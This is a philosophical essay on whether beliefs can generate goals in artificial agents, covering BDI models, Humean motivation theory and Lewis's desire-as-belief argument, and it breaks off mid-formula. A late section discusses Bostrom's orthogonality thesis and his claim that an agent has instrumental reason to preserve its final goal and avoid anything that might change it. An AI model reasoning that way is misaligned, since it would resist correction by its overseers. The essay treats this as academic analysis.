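# Whether beliefs can generate goals in artificial agents

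## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Accounts of action in philosophy and artificial intelligence usually give an agent two kinds of inner state, beliefs, which represent how the world is, and something else, most often desires, which move the agent to act. Philosophers have long disputed whether the two kinds are separate or whether a belief can sometimes move an agent to act as well. The dispute matters in practice to anyone building an artificial agent that works out its own goals, because the program must contain a definite step that produces a goal, and the designer has to decide what goes into that step.

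Jan Broersen and colleagues gave an example in a 2002 paper on BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires), a rule-based design for agents. An agent sees an advertisement and comes to believe that ice cream is available. It then desires an ice cream, intends to buy one, and takes on an obligation to pay.

Which step supplied the motive? It may have been the belief, since the desire appeared only afterward. But the same belief has no such effect on an agent that does not care for ice cream, so perhaps the motive was a liking the agent already had, and the advertisement only triggered it. The obligation complicates things further, since it can move the agent to hand over money it does not want to part with.

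### Four readings of "beliefs generate goals"

The phrase can mean at least four things, and someone can accept one of them and reject another without contradiction.

To say that a belief generates a goal can mean that the belief is itself a motive. On this reading, the belief that ice cream is available, or more plausibly a belief about what is good (that an ice cream would be good on a hot day), moves the agent without the help of a desire. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds instead that no belief motivates without a distinct desire.

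A weaker claim is that a belief triggers a motive the agent was already disposed to form. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, discuss a robot that adopts the goal of recharging when its battery falls below half. Such a robot has no reason to top up at 90 per cent, even if it is next to a charger with nothing else to do. They instead propose a rule that more charge is desirable whenever the battery is below full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. The robot's information about its battery triggers the desire to recharge because the rule links the two, and a robot with the same information but no such rule would not try to recharge.

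Or a belief may determine which motives can become goals. If the agent learns that the shop has closed, it may still want ice cream, but that desire will not become a goal. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, list several reasons why an agent might not adopt a desire as a goal. It may believe that the desired state already holds or that it cannot bring that state about, or it may have a more important desire that conflicts. They assume that an agent's goals are a subset of the desires it has derived. Under that assumption, a belief can keep a desire from becoming a goal but cannot create a goal without a matching desire.

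Finally, motivation may pass through a belief, from a goal to its means or its consequences. Wassel and Thomason describe a traveller who unpacks in a hotel and finds no toothpaste. Later, passing a drugstore on the way to an appointment, the traveller forms the intention to buy some. On their analysis, the traveller has a standing desire to brush at bedtime and knows that brushing requires toothpaste. A further rule turns a desire to perform an action into a desire, with the same priority, for the resources it requires. Without the standing desire, the traveller would have no motive to have toothpaste. Consequences are harder to handle than means, because if motivation also passed through beliefs about consequences, an agent that wanted an ice cream and believed that eating it would spoil its dinner would come to want a spoiled dinner.

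Boella and colleagues give beliefs three roles in reasoning about goals. Beliefs turn conditional desires into unconditional ones, influence which desires the agent adopts as goals, and help it select plans. They call the second role universally accepted. The first role corresponds to triggering, the second to deciding what can become a goal, and the third, more loosely, to passing motivation along, because choosing a plan is not quite the same as coming to want its steps. None of these roles has a belief motivating the agent by itself, but that reflects how they set up their agents and doesn't show that a belief could not do so.

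### The attitudes

The words for these states have everyday meanings that overlap, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning | In the ice cream example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | a state that represents how the world is, was or will be | ice cream is available |
| Desire | an internal motive, which may conflict with other desires and with what the agent believes possible | to have an ice cream |
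| Obligation | an external motive, such as a norm or a promise, which the agent can violate | to pay |
| Intention | a goal or plan that the agent adopted earlier and still holds to | to buy an ice cream |
| Goal | a state of affairs that the agent has selected to bring about, after settling conflicts among its attitudes | having an ice cream, if the desire for it wins out |
| Plan | a sequence of actions for achieving a goal | go to the shop, order, pay |

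Motivating states are states that move an agent to act, and the usual candidates are desires, obligations and intentions. Not all writers on agents define these terms the same way. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, count goals, preferences and values as desires, and use "intentions" for the desires that an agent has adopted for active pursuit. Much of what they call generating desires would count in this report as a step towards generating goals.

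### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. For example, an agent may believe that there is butter in the basket, or it may want there to be. Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit.

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and he should go back for butter. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. The two lists may match word for word. Beliefs are like the detective's list, in that the agent should change them to match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list, in that the world has to change to match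 them.

Turning this picture into a definition has proved hard. Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, tried in 1994 to define the difference between belief and desire by how they function. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent has a perception with the content that not *p*, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes the agent to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with the example of the puddles that drivers seem to see on hot, dry roads. An experienced driver has a perception with the content that the road is wet but no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. One could add that the agent must take the perception to be accurate, but that is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular.

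Some desires also give way to contrary evidence, as beliefs are supposed to. Sobel and Copp's fair-weather fan really wants her team to win, but she loses the desire once the team starts losing. Intentions raise another difficulty, because a new desire not to visit Paris tends to remove an intention to visit it, much as evidence removes a belief. Describing how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond doesn't help much, since someone still has to say, without mentioning belief, what they ought to respond to.

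These are good objections to direction of fit as a definition, but they are weaker objections to using it to sort clear cases. The designer of a rule-based agent needs little more than that, because they have labelled every attitude by hand. Nobody has labelled the internal states that a system learns from data, so the lack of a definition is a bigger problem there.

Direction of fit also makes the original question more precise. In *BOID*, a revision of the 2002 design, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) point out that BOID takes in observations, which have to fit the world, and outputs goals, which the world has to fit. The direction of fit changes somewhere in between. In the ice cream example, it changes between "ice cream is available" and the desire to have one. The four readings differ on what a belief contributes to that change and on what happens before and after it.

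### The belief-desire-intention model

The question did not arise in classical artificial intelligence planning because the goal was part of the input. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe the field's usual task as a search through possible actions for a sequence that will achieve a particular goal. Decision theory, their other point of comparison, was about how to weigh a given list of competing alternatives.

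Their own proposal drew on a book by one of them, the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. An agent that has planned to attend a meeting can work out how to get there and ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, without continuing to weigh everything else it might do that afternoon. This matters for agents with limited time to think, because the world may change while they deliberate. The 1988 architecture accordingly stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately, which gave the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model its name. It also separates the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows, which are beliefs about which actions have which effects. An agent that knows how to get an ice cream has a belief, but it intends to get one only once it has settled on doing so.

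Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) gave the model a logic in which intention has equal status with belief and desire. In *BDI Agents* (1995) they describe the three as the informational, motivational and deliberative states of a system. Their main example is air traffic control. Someone may ask the system to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize use of the runway, and it may be unable to do all three. Desires in their sense can therefore conflict, which is how they distinguish them from the goals of earlier planning systems. But the desires still come from outside the system, as things it "is asked to accomplish". They say an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires and can only choose what to do with its intentions.

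Rao and Georgeff report a condition, from earlier work by Cohen and Levesque, that if an agent believes a proposition, it will desire it. This is a much weaker claim about beliefs generating goals than it sounds. In this family of logics, an attitude corresponds to a set of possible worlds, and the condition requires every world the agent desires to be one it believes possible. Whatever is true in every world it believes possible is then true in every world it desires. An agent that believes the sun will rise therefore "desires" the sunrise in this formal sense, but the belief doesn't motivate it.

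Bratman and colleagues come closer to letting beliefs produce goals. The opportunity analyzer in their architecture proposes new options when the agent's beliefs about its surroundings change. These options need not be means to anything the agent already intends, but they are opportunities to satisfy desires or avoid threats, so the agent must already care about something.

The usual BDI cycle, as Agiollo and Omicini describe it, has a step called option generation, which takes the agent's updated beliefs and current intentions and produces desires. A filter then reduces these desires to intentions. A diagram of the cycle would show desires coming out of beliefs, but whether beliefs actually generate them depends on how option generation works, which few people studied for a long time. Wassel and Thomason complain that research on planning agents concentrated on how to reach goals and gave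 little attention to how reasonable goals arise from raw desires. They note that an early system by Georgeff and Ingrand does create subgoals, but apparently its designers had to write all the procedures, and the conditions that trigger them, by hand. Of the 98 papers on machine learning in BDI-like agents that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 81 deal with representing beliefs or with planning, and they find work on generating desires still lacking. They suspect this is because it is hard to check what a learned component produces at that step.

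### Default rules and extensions

Researchers who have modelled how agents generate goals have mostly used default rules. A default rule has the form "if *a*, then *b*, unless *b* contradicts what the agent has already concluded". For example, from "this animal is a bird", an agent may conclude that the animal flies, unless the agent already knows that it does not. Each rule in an agent is also labelled as a belief, desire, obligation or intention rule, according to the attitude that licenses its conclusion.

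Suppose that the ice cream agent decided some time ago to keep to a diet. It has three rules:

1. Belief rule: if there is an advertisement, then ice cream is available.
2. Desire rule: if ice cream is available, then the agent eats one.
3. Intention rule: if ice cream is available, then the agent does not eat one.

The agent observes an advertisement. Only rule 1 has its condition met, so the agent applies it and adds "ice cream is available". Now rules 2 and 3 both have their condition met. If the agent applies rule 2 first, it adds "the agent eats one", and rule 3 drops out because its conclusion would contradict this. No further rule applies, and the result is

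{advertisement, available, eats}.

If it applies rule 3 first, rule 2 drops out instead, and the result is

{advertisement, available, does not eat}.

Each of these sets is an extension, which is a consistent set of conclusions that the agent reaches by applying default rules until no more apply. The rules alone do not determine which extension to prefer. Wassel and Thomason compare this to a man in bed whose ambition and laziness are equally strong. He must either get up or stay there, but his motives do not determine which. A priority function breaks the tie by giving each rule a number, which determines which applicable rule the agent uses first. If the intention rule comes before the desire rule, only the second extension remains, and the agent keeps to the diet.

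The outcome depends on what the agent observes. Without an advertisement, none of the three rules applies, and the agent has neither the desire nor the conflict. If it sees both the advertisement and a sign saying "sold out", applying rule 1 would contradict what it knows, so it doesn't conclude that ice cream is available, and rules 2 and 3 don't apply.

The notation can mislead, because the first extension lists "available" and "eats" together although the agent believes the first and only desires the second. Wassel and Thomason warn that rules for belief and rules for desire must stay separate, or the agent may engage in wishful thinking, concluding that something is true because it wants it to be. They also admit that extensions handle compromise badly, and they leave this as an open problem. A dieter who wants cheesecake and wants equally to keep to the diet might sensibly order a low-calorie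 dessert, but no extension contains that dessert because no rule mentions it.

Rule 2 is also open to interpretation. The agent had to believe that ice cream was available before it could want one, and the rule took it from that belief to the desire. A follower of Hume can regard the rule as a conditional desire that the agent already had before the advertisement. An opponent can say that the rule only describes what this agent does when it acquires the belief, in which case the belief produced the desire without any earlier desire.

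## Whether a belief can motivate by itself

The Humean reading of a rule that leads from a belief to a desire rests on an argument in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and cannot hold back a passion. By "reason" he means the faculty that works out what is true, and by "passions" he means desires as well as emotions.

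Hume considers two kinds of reasoning. One concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The other concerns causes and effects. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel averse to it or drawn to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever would cause that pain or pleasure. We find those causes by reasoning, so when our reasoning changes, our actions change too. But knowing that one thing causes another would not move us if we were indifferent to both. Someone who learns that the left-hand road goes to Norwich has no motive to take it unless they care about getting to Norwich, or about something on the way.

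Hume argues that if reason alone cannot produce an action, it cannot oppose a passion either. Holding back a passion takes an opposing impulse, and anything that can supply one could also produce an action. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume's supporting argument is now less widely accepted. He thinks that a passion does not represent anything. Being angry no more refers to some other object than being sick or more than five feet tall does. Only representations can be true or false, so a passion conflicts with reason only if it comes with a false belief, and preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Most Humeans today think that a desire does have a content, for example that there be butter in the basket, and they distinguish it from a belief by its direction of fit, which is a different argument and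 needs its own defence.

Hume also seems to allow that a belief can produce a desire, which is more than his slogan suggests. In his example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and the longing stops once someone convinces him that it isn't. On his account, the expectation of pleasure comes before the attraction. That expectation looks very much like a belief. He does rule out a belief producing an action with no passion in between. A stricter Humean could reply that the expectation only gave a new object to a standing desire, the "general appetite to good" that Hume counts among our passions.

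People often say they did something because it was sensible, and that they felt no desire to do it. Hume answers that some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we notice them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. This is plausible in many cases, but it means that failing to find a desire by introspection never counts against the theory, which became a problem for his successors.

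### Smith's three premises

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, put the case in a form that does not depend on feelings, or on the idea that passions have no content. His argument is about motivating reasons, which are the psychological states that explain why someone acted, whether or not anything justified the action. It has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
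2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

So every motivating reason includes a desire, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) Smith adds that it must also include a belief. On his account, an agent has a motivating reason to do X if and only if, for some Y, it has a desire to do Y and a suitably related belief that by doing X it would do Y. If someone walks to the shop, for example, they must want something, such as an ice cream, and believe that walking there will get them one.

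Smith's first premise faces two objections. The first is that people usually give facts as their reasons, as when someone says she left early because her train was at six. Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), holds that the reasons we act for are things of this kind and not states of our own minds. Smith can agree that we often use the word "reason" that way, because his premise is about states that explain an action by its purpose. Actions with no evident purpose are harder for him to explain. Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) collected examples of actions, such as jumping for joy, that people do intentionally without trying to achieve anything by them. One can reply that the action is itself the goal, but then having a goal means little more than doing something on purpose.

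Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, defends the second premise. If someone has the goal of eating an ice cream and has no ice cream, that is a reason to get one, not to drop the goal. Few people would dispute this, but the word "must" can mean two things. It may concern what the agent ought to change when the state and the world don't match, as with the shopper and his list, or what the state in fact disposes the agent to do. The second premise is plausible on either meaning, but the third requires the one about dispositions, since Smith defines desires by how they function. If "must" changes its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow, and the objections of Sobel and Copp make it hard to find one meaning that works for both.

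Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Hopes, wishes and intentions, like desires, have contents that the world would have to change to match. Smith's answer, according to Richard Holton's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is to replace "desire" with "pro-attitude", a broader term borrowed from Donald Davidson. Holton warns that this could make the theory trivial, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, every action has a desire behind it by definition. This is a real danger, since philosophers often use "desire" simply to mean a motivational state, as PhilPapers' overview *desire and motivation* notes. A chapter called *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* makes the objection from the agent's point of view. If I examine my motives carefully and find no desire, but a Humean insists that there must have been one because I acted, then the Humean's hypothesis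 is guaranteed to be true whatever I find.

The Humean can partly answer this by pointing out that people do deny desires they have. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives the example of someone who says they don't want to go to work. They mean that they get no pleasure from it, and if pressed they would admit that they want to go in order to pay the rent. This answers many supposed counterexamples, but it is less help with a person who understands the question, thinks about it and still finds no desire.

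The broad version of the premise commits an agent's designer to very little. If desires, obligations and intentions all count as pro-attitudes, the Humean claim is only that something other than a belief must be present when the agent acts. But this version leaves open where the pro-attitude came from, which the designer needs to know to write the goal-generating step.

### Desires that reasons produce

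In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but thought this did little to settle whether a belief can motivate by itself. Some desires, like hunger, come over us. Others, which he calls motivated desires, are "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". Suppose I believe that I will have a toothache next month unless I see a dentist now. If I go, I in some sense want to avoid the toothache, but on Nagel's view I need not have started with a desire for my future comfort. I may have recognised that I would have a reason to avoid the pain when it came, and that this gave me a reason to act now, and the desire followed. He thought altruism could work the same way, starting from the recognition of other people's reasons.

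In his reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit also complains that Smith neither made the central issue between the two sides clear nor gave arguments that would settle it.

In his 1988 paper, Smith responds directly to Nagel and begins by giving up part of Hume's position. Hume thought that we can criticise a desire only by criticising a belief behind it, as when a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is really gin mixed with petrol. But suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and has no desire to buy it. He is being irrational, even though there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs or how he forms them. So there seems to be a norm for forming desires, just as there is a norm that someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, ought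 to believe *q*. The norm for desires needs some qualification, because someone who wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance is not irrational for having no desire to kill her.

Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that once we admit one norm of this kind, we cannot rule out others without further argument, and some of those might lead from beliefs alone to a desire. Smith constructs an example in the spirit of Nagel: if you believe that someone wants something, and that you can help bring it about by doing a certain thing, you ought to want to do that thing. In a rational person, those two beliefs would then produce a desire, much as believing *p* and "if *p* then *q*" produces the belief that *q*. Korsgaard concluded that no one had shown that beliefs cannot be motives.

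Smith does not deny that there could be such norms, but he denies that the beliefs would then be motives. When I infer *q* from two other beliefs, those beliefs explain why I believe it, but nobody would call them my motives. In ordinary English, a "motivated" belief is one I hold because I want it to be true. A motive embodies a goal, and a belief cannot do that because it has the wrong direction of fit. So a belief might give rise to a desire, and rationally explain it, without motivating it. Smith thinks that Nagel and Korsgaard have misdescribed their own view and insists that the point is not merely about words.

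He may be right about that, but he has conceded most of what Nagel wanted. If a rational agent with the right beliefs would form a new desire without deriving it from any earlier desire, then its beliefs would have generated a goal. A desire would still come between the belief and the action, but the belief would have produced it. Smith's argument allows a desire to originate this way, because it only restricts what kind of state can directly motivate an action.

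Written as a default rule, Korsgaard's possible norm would be a desire rule whose condition contains only beliefs: if someone wants a thing and the agent can provide it, the agent wants to provide it. Smith's argument gives a designer no reason to leave out such a rule, because it requires only that the rule's conclusion count as a desire. Rationalists think that any rational agent would have to follow some rules like this, while Humeans think that an agent without them may be cold but makes no mistake. Neither the concept of a motive nor direction of fit can settle this disagreement, and Smith himself says that this part of his argument does not show whether such norms exist.

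### Besires and the listless person

Other critics deny that the desire is even a separate step. In papers from the late 1970s, John McDowell argues that a virtuous person's view of a situation is enough to explain what they do. Suppose two people know that a friend is in trouble. One sees this as a reason to skip a party and go to help, and the other notices it but is not moved. We can add that the first person wanted to help, but on McDowell's account this only records that the situation, as they saw it, moved them. Dancy extended this view to action in general in *Moral Reasons* (1993). On his account, beliefs do the motivating, and to desire something is simply to be in the state of being motivated.

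The obvious Humean reply is that the two people differ in what they care about. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, reports Smith's version, that a virtuous person reliably does what they judge right because being virtuous consists partly in having certain desires. Ordinary beliefs and desires can then explain the whole pattern. McDowell could answer that nobody without the concern would see the friend's trouble in quite that way. That may be so, but it leaves open whether seeing the trouble that way and having the concern are one state or two that usually go together.

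J. E. J. Altham named the one-state view in 1986 by coining "besire" for a state that is both a belief and a desire. Smith's first objection is that such a state would be incoherent, because under his definitions of belief and desire, a perception that not *p* would tend both to remove the state and to leave it in place.

Bromwich points out that this objection fails if the two halves have different contents. Take the belief that adultery is wrong. I would give it up if I found a decisive reason to think it false, so it responds to evidence as a belief should. But it disposes me to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong, which would make no sense. The same state can therefore fit the world with respect to one proposition and dispose me to make the world fit another.

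So Smith needs his other objection, that moral belief and motivation can separate. If moral beliefs were besires, nobody could, even in principle, believe that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. But in 1979 Michael Stocker had drawn attention to people who are listless or depressed. Such a person may still believe, for the same reasons as before, that they ought to help their family, but no longer feel moved to do anything about it. Smith thinks this is a common part of moral experience. If he is right, the belief and the motive are distinct, because the belief can remain after the motive is gone.

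Bromwich replies that we commonly observe only that depressed people say they still believe they ought to act. This leaves open whether they fully believe and understand it. She cites clinical studies linking depression to irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of oneself, one's surroundings and the future. She thinks Smith was not entitled to assume that depression removes motivation but leaves judgement intact.

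Bromwich is right about who has the burden of proof, but the clinical evidence is not enough to establish her view. Someone can think that they are worthless, or that nothing will turn out well, and still believe that they ought to phone their sister. A single possible person who has that belief intact but has lost the motive would be enough for the Humean, so Bromwich has to say that there could never be one. If the only sign that a listless person's belief is defective is that it fails to motivate them, her position is consistent, but she has protected it much as Humeans protect theirs when they insist on an undetected desire.

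Bromwich defends a form of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement has a built-in connection to motivation. She holds that anyone who believes an action is right will have some motivation to do it. Smith holds a weaker version, on which a person who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He can therefore accept that a listless person may judge an action right without being motivated to do it, and describe that person as practically irrational.

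Bromwich also argues that all beliefs, not just moral ones, dispose us to act, as well as to think, feel and expect. She describes a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are an endangered species of marine turtle. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head. She later says she hadn't realised any marine turtles were becoming extinct, and she isn't surprised when a reputable source contradicts her supposed belief. It is hard to see how Margot could have the belief at all.

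The example supports the idea that beliefs involve dispositions. But Bromwich has to stipulate that Margot has no desire to be dishonest, and a Humean will point to this stipulation. If Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, the same belief would lead her to shake her head. So what the belief disposes her to do seems to depend on what she wants. Bromwich says that a belief disposes us to act as if its content were true, but many actions fit this description. Someone who believes that the turtles are endangered might donate to a reserve, or buy up shells before the price rises.

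### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory accepts the Humean slogan that only desires motivate, but argues that desires are themselves beliefs. He set this out in the book *Desire as Belief* (2021) and in an earlier chapter, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*. In the chapter he proposes that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. For example, wanting to read Asimov's *Foundation* is believing that there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. The reasons need not be moral or strong.

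One advantage of the view is that it explains how moral judgements could be beliefs and still motivate us, even if only desires motivate. It also explains why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers me a spare plane ticket to China, I will decide whether I want it by thinking about the food, the sights and the weather. If a trailer makes a film look thrilling but reliable friends tell me it is terrible, I may well not want to see it. A Humean who strictly separates belief from desire has to explain each of these changes by a more general desire, such as wanting to see good films.

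Gregory gives the same answer as Bromwich on direction of fit, which is that one state can have two contents. The state represents it as true that I have a reason to act, and it represents my acting as something to be made true. "Belief" and "desire" may be two names for this state that draw attention to different features, as a multi-purpose penknife might have several names.

Gregory's account of the listless person is better than Bromwich's, which has to find something wrong with the belief. Gregory says that the listless person keeps the belief and the desire, and has lost only the motivation. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but does not always do so. A smoker who knows she has good reason to quit but carries on still wants to quit, as she would say if asked, and that is why her situation is frustrating.

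A Humean can accept this description of the smoker, since everyone agrees that desires sometimes fail to move us. The extreme case is more difficult for Gregory. Suppose someone admits that there is a reason to write to an old friend, yet feels no regret about not writing and wouldn't write even if it were no trouble. Smith defines desire by its dispositions, so he would say that this person has a belief and no desire. Gregory has to say that the person has a desire whose power never shows. I don't think examples alone can settle which use of the word is better, but Gregory's answer does block the quick argument that listlessness shows belief and desire to be separate states.

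Addiction raises the opposite problem, because an addict may crave heroin while thinking she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her far too strongly, or that what moves her is a primitive drive rather than a desire, or both. But if a drive can move someone without a belief about reasons, then some motivating states are distinct from belief, even if Gregory doesn't call them desires.

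Gregory treats animals similarly. A cat that wants milk may have a minimal grasp of what a reason is, or it may have only drives. In the same passage he gives our saying that computers "want" things as an example of loose talk. The recharging robot described earlier could hardly be said to believe anything about reasons. By this standard it has a drive, linked to its battery level by a rule, and the theory does not apply to how it gets its goals. The theory would apply only to an agent that could represent something as counting in favour of an action. Gregory sets aside David Lewis's formal objection to views like this one, and stating that objection requires some decision theory.

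### Whether a machine that learned moral truths would act on them

John Danaher calls one argument the "motivating belief objection": if there are moral truths and a very capable machine learns them, it will act on them. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group, reproduces the passage. If some moral facts motivate whoever grasps them, then a sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and perhaps we would have less to fear from it, though Danaher notes that this last step depends on what the moral truth turns out to be.

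Philosophers expect different things of a machine that makes accurate moral statements, depending on which of three claims they reject: that moral judgements express beliefs, that moral judgements are necessarily connected to motivation, and that no belief is necessarily connected to a desire. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (2024) describes how Smith's book organised a generation of work on the subject around the conflict between these claims. Expressivists reject the first claim, and would say that a machine with no moral motivation has not made moral judgements, however accurate its statements. Externalists reject the second, so they can allow that a machine might know what is right without being motivated to do it. Smith's weaker form of internalism also allows this, provided the machine counts as practically irrational. Anti-Humeans reject the third, and only they can predict that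 the machine's beliefs will motivate it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) tries to avoid choosing between these views. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A superintelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

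The thesis has some modest exceptions. A system with very little memory may be unable to hold complicated goals, and one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy.

If Hume was right, the motivating belief objection fails. Bostrom also gives three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong.

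The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs supply. This possibility defends the prediction about the machine's behaviour better than it defends the thesis, because a sand-counting machine that felt some pull from morality and always overruled it would still have a motive its designers never gave it. A rationalist might also deny that the pull would stay weak in an agent that fully understood the matter.

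A more promising reply is that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Believing that lying is wrong is different from believing that people think it is wrong. A machine that predicts human behaviour well will need many beliefs of the second kind, but it may not need any of the first. Similarly, someone who had studied a foreign religion for years could predict what its followers would condemn without sharing any of their beliefs. This reply depends, however, on the assumption that moral knowledge doesn't help with prediction and planning.

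Finally, it might be possible to build a powerful system so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, and the arguments about Hume don't rule this out. Such a system could pursue a goal without having any of the states the dispute is about.

Bostrom also grants, for the sake of argument, that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated by them. His thesis could still hold, because a machine might be excellent at instrumental reasoning and lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning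 how to satisfy this preference.

Bostrom and the internalist are in surprising agreement here. Bromwich defends the link between moral belief and motivation by suggesting that people who are not moved may not fully believe or understand. If internalism explains the listless person this way, it offers little reassurance about machines. A machine could pass any ethics exam, and we would not know until it acted whether it had the kind of understanding that motivates.

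Bostrom also thinks that an agent with a final goal has an instrumental reason to keep it, because the agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. The sand-counter would therefore have a reason to avoid anything that might change that goal, possibly including moral reflection. He allows exceptions, such as an agent whose final goals include becoming motivated by certain values. Learning what is right would lead that agent to new goals. But a Humean can explain this case, since the new goals come from a desire the agent already had. A Humean can also accept Bostrom's claim that new information routinely changes any agent's subgoals.

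Much of the argument for the orthogonality thesis depends on how intelligence is defined, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticize it on that point in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine the thesis as a premise in the standard argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. That argument also needs the premise that machines may become intelligent enough for us to lose control of them. They think this second premise requires general intelligence, the kind that lets people think about anything, including whether their goals are worth having. In their view, orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. The standard argument is therefore invalid if its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and one of the premises is false if they use it in the same sense.

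This is a better objection than the simple claim that clever machines would be good. It assumes only that a system able to outthink us about everything could also think about its goals, not that beliefs motivate by themselves. But a system can reflect on a goal without revising it. The sand-counter could consider whether counting sand is worthwhile, conclude that it isn't, and continue, unless something connects the conclusion to its motives. Smith and Korsgaard left open whether anything must connect them. Bostrom can add that skill at planning and prediction might be enough to make a system dangerous, whether or not it is intelligent in the fuller sense. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental systems could do serious damage through bad design or misuse, but do not think superintelligence would be the cause.

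In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen starts from a practical difficulty that Bostrom himself emphasises, which is that the goals we would want to give a machine are too complicated to write down in advance. If the machine has to learn its final goals, it must in effect reason about what they are. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, and that its reasoning about its own goals could therefore be ethical reasoning.

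The first half of this seems right, and it importantly qualifies the picture of a machine with a fixed goal and growing knowledge. For a machine of this kind, a belief about what its goal is helps determine what it does. A Humean will say that the motive still comes from whatever in the design makes the machine pursue the goal it believes it has, rather than from the belief. Petersen can accept that, because his argument needs only the content of the goal to depend on belief.

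The second half is much more doubtful. A machine could find that the boundary between its goals and ours is blurred and still give ours no weight, just as a person can doubt that a sharp line separates them from their neighbour without sharing the neighbour's taste in music. The machine would also need a rule that leads from believing that another agent has a goal to desiring to promote it. Smith used almost exactly this norm to illustrate Korsgaard's argument.

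## Lewis's argument against treating desires as beliefs

Smith left open whether rationality could require an agent with certain beliefs to form a certain desire. An obvious candidate is that an agent should want each thing exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. In *Desire as belief* (*Mind*, 1988; reprinted in a 1999 collection of his papers), David Lewis argued that no agent can meet this requirement if it also responds to evidence in the standard way.

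Lewis starts with a hiring decision. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your fair-minded and likeable old friend, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent says that this belief moved you against all your desires. Lewis answers that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

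The opponent can accept this and add that a cold desire is just a belief about what is good. Hájek and Pettit (2004) report in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis thought it made no difference whether we call such states desires necessarily connected to beliefs, beliefs that function like desires, or both at once, like Altham's besires. He meant his argument to work against all three views.

### The thesis

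Decision theorists represent an agent's beliefs by probabilities and its desires by numerical values. Lewis takes his formula for values from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The value of a proposition A is the average of the values of the different ways A could be true, each weighted by its probability given A. For example, an agent might care only about having an ice cream tonight, which is worth 1 to it, while going without is worth 0. If it has an 80 per cent chance of getting one given that it goes to the shop, going to the shop has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

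Lewis's target, which he calls the desire-as-belief thesis, is that for every proposition A there is another proposition, "A is good", such that

V(A) = P(A is good),

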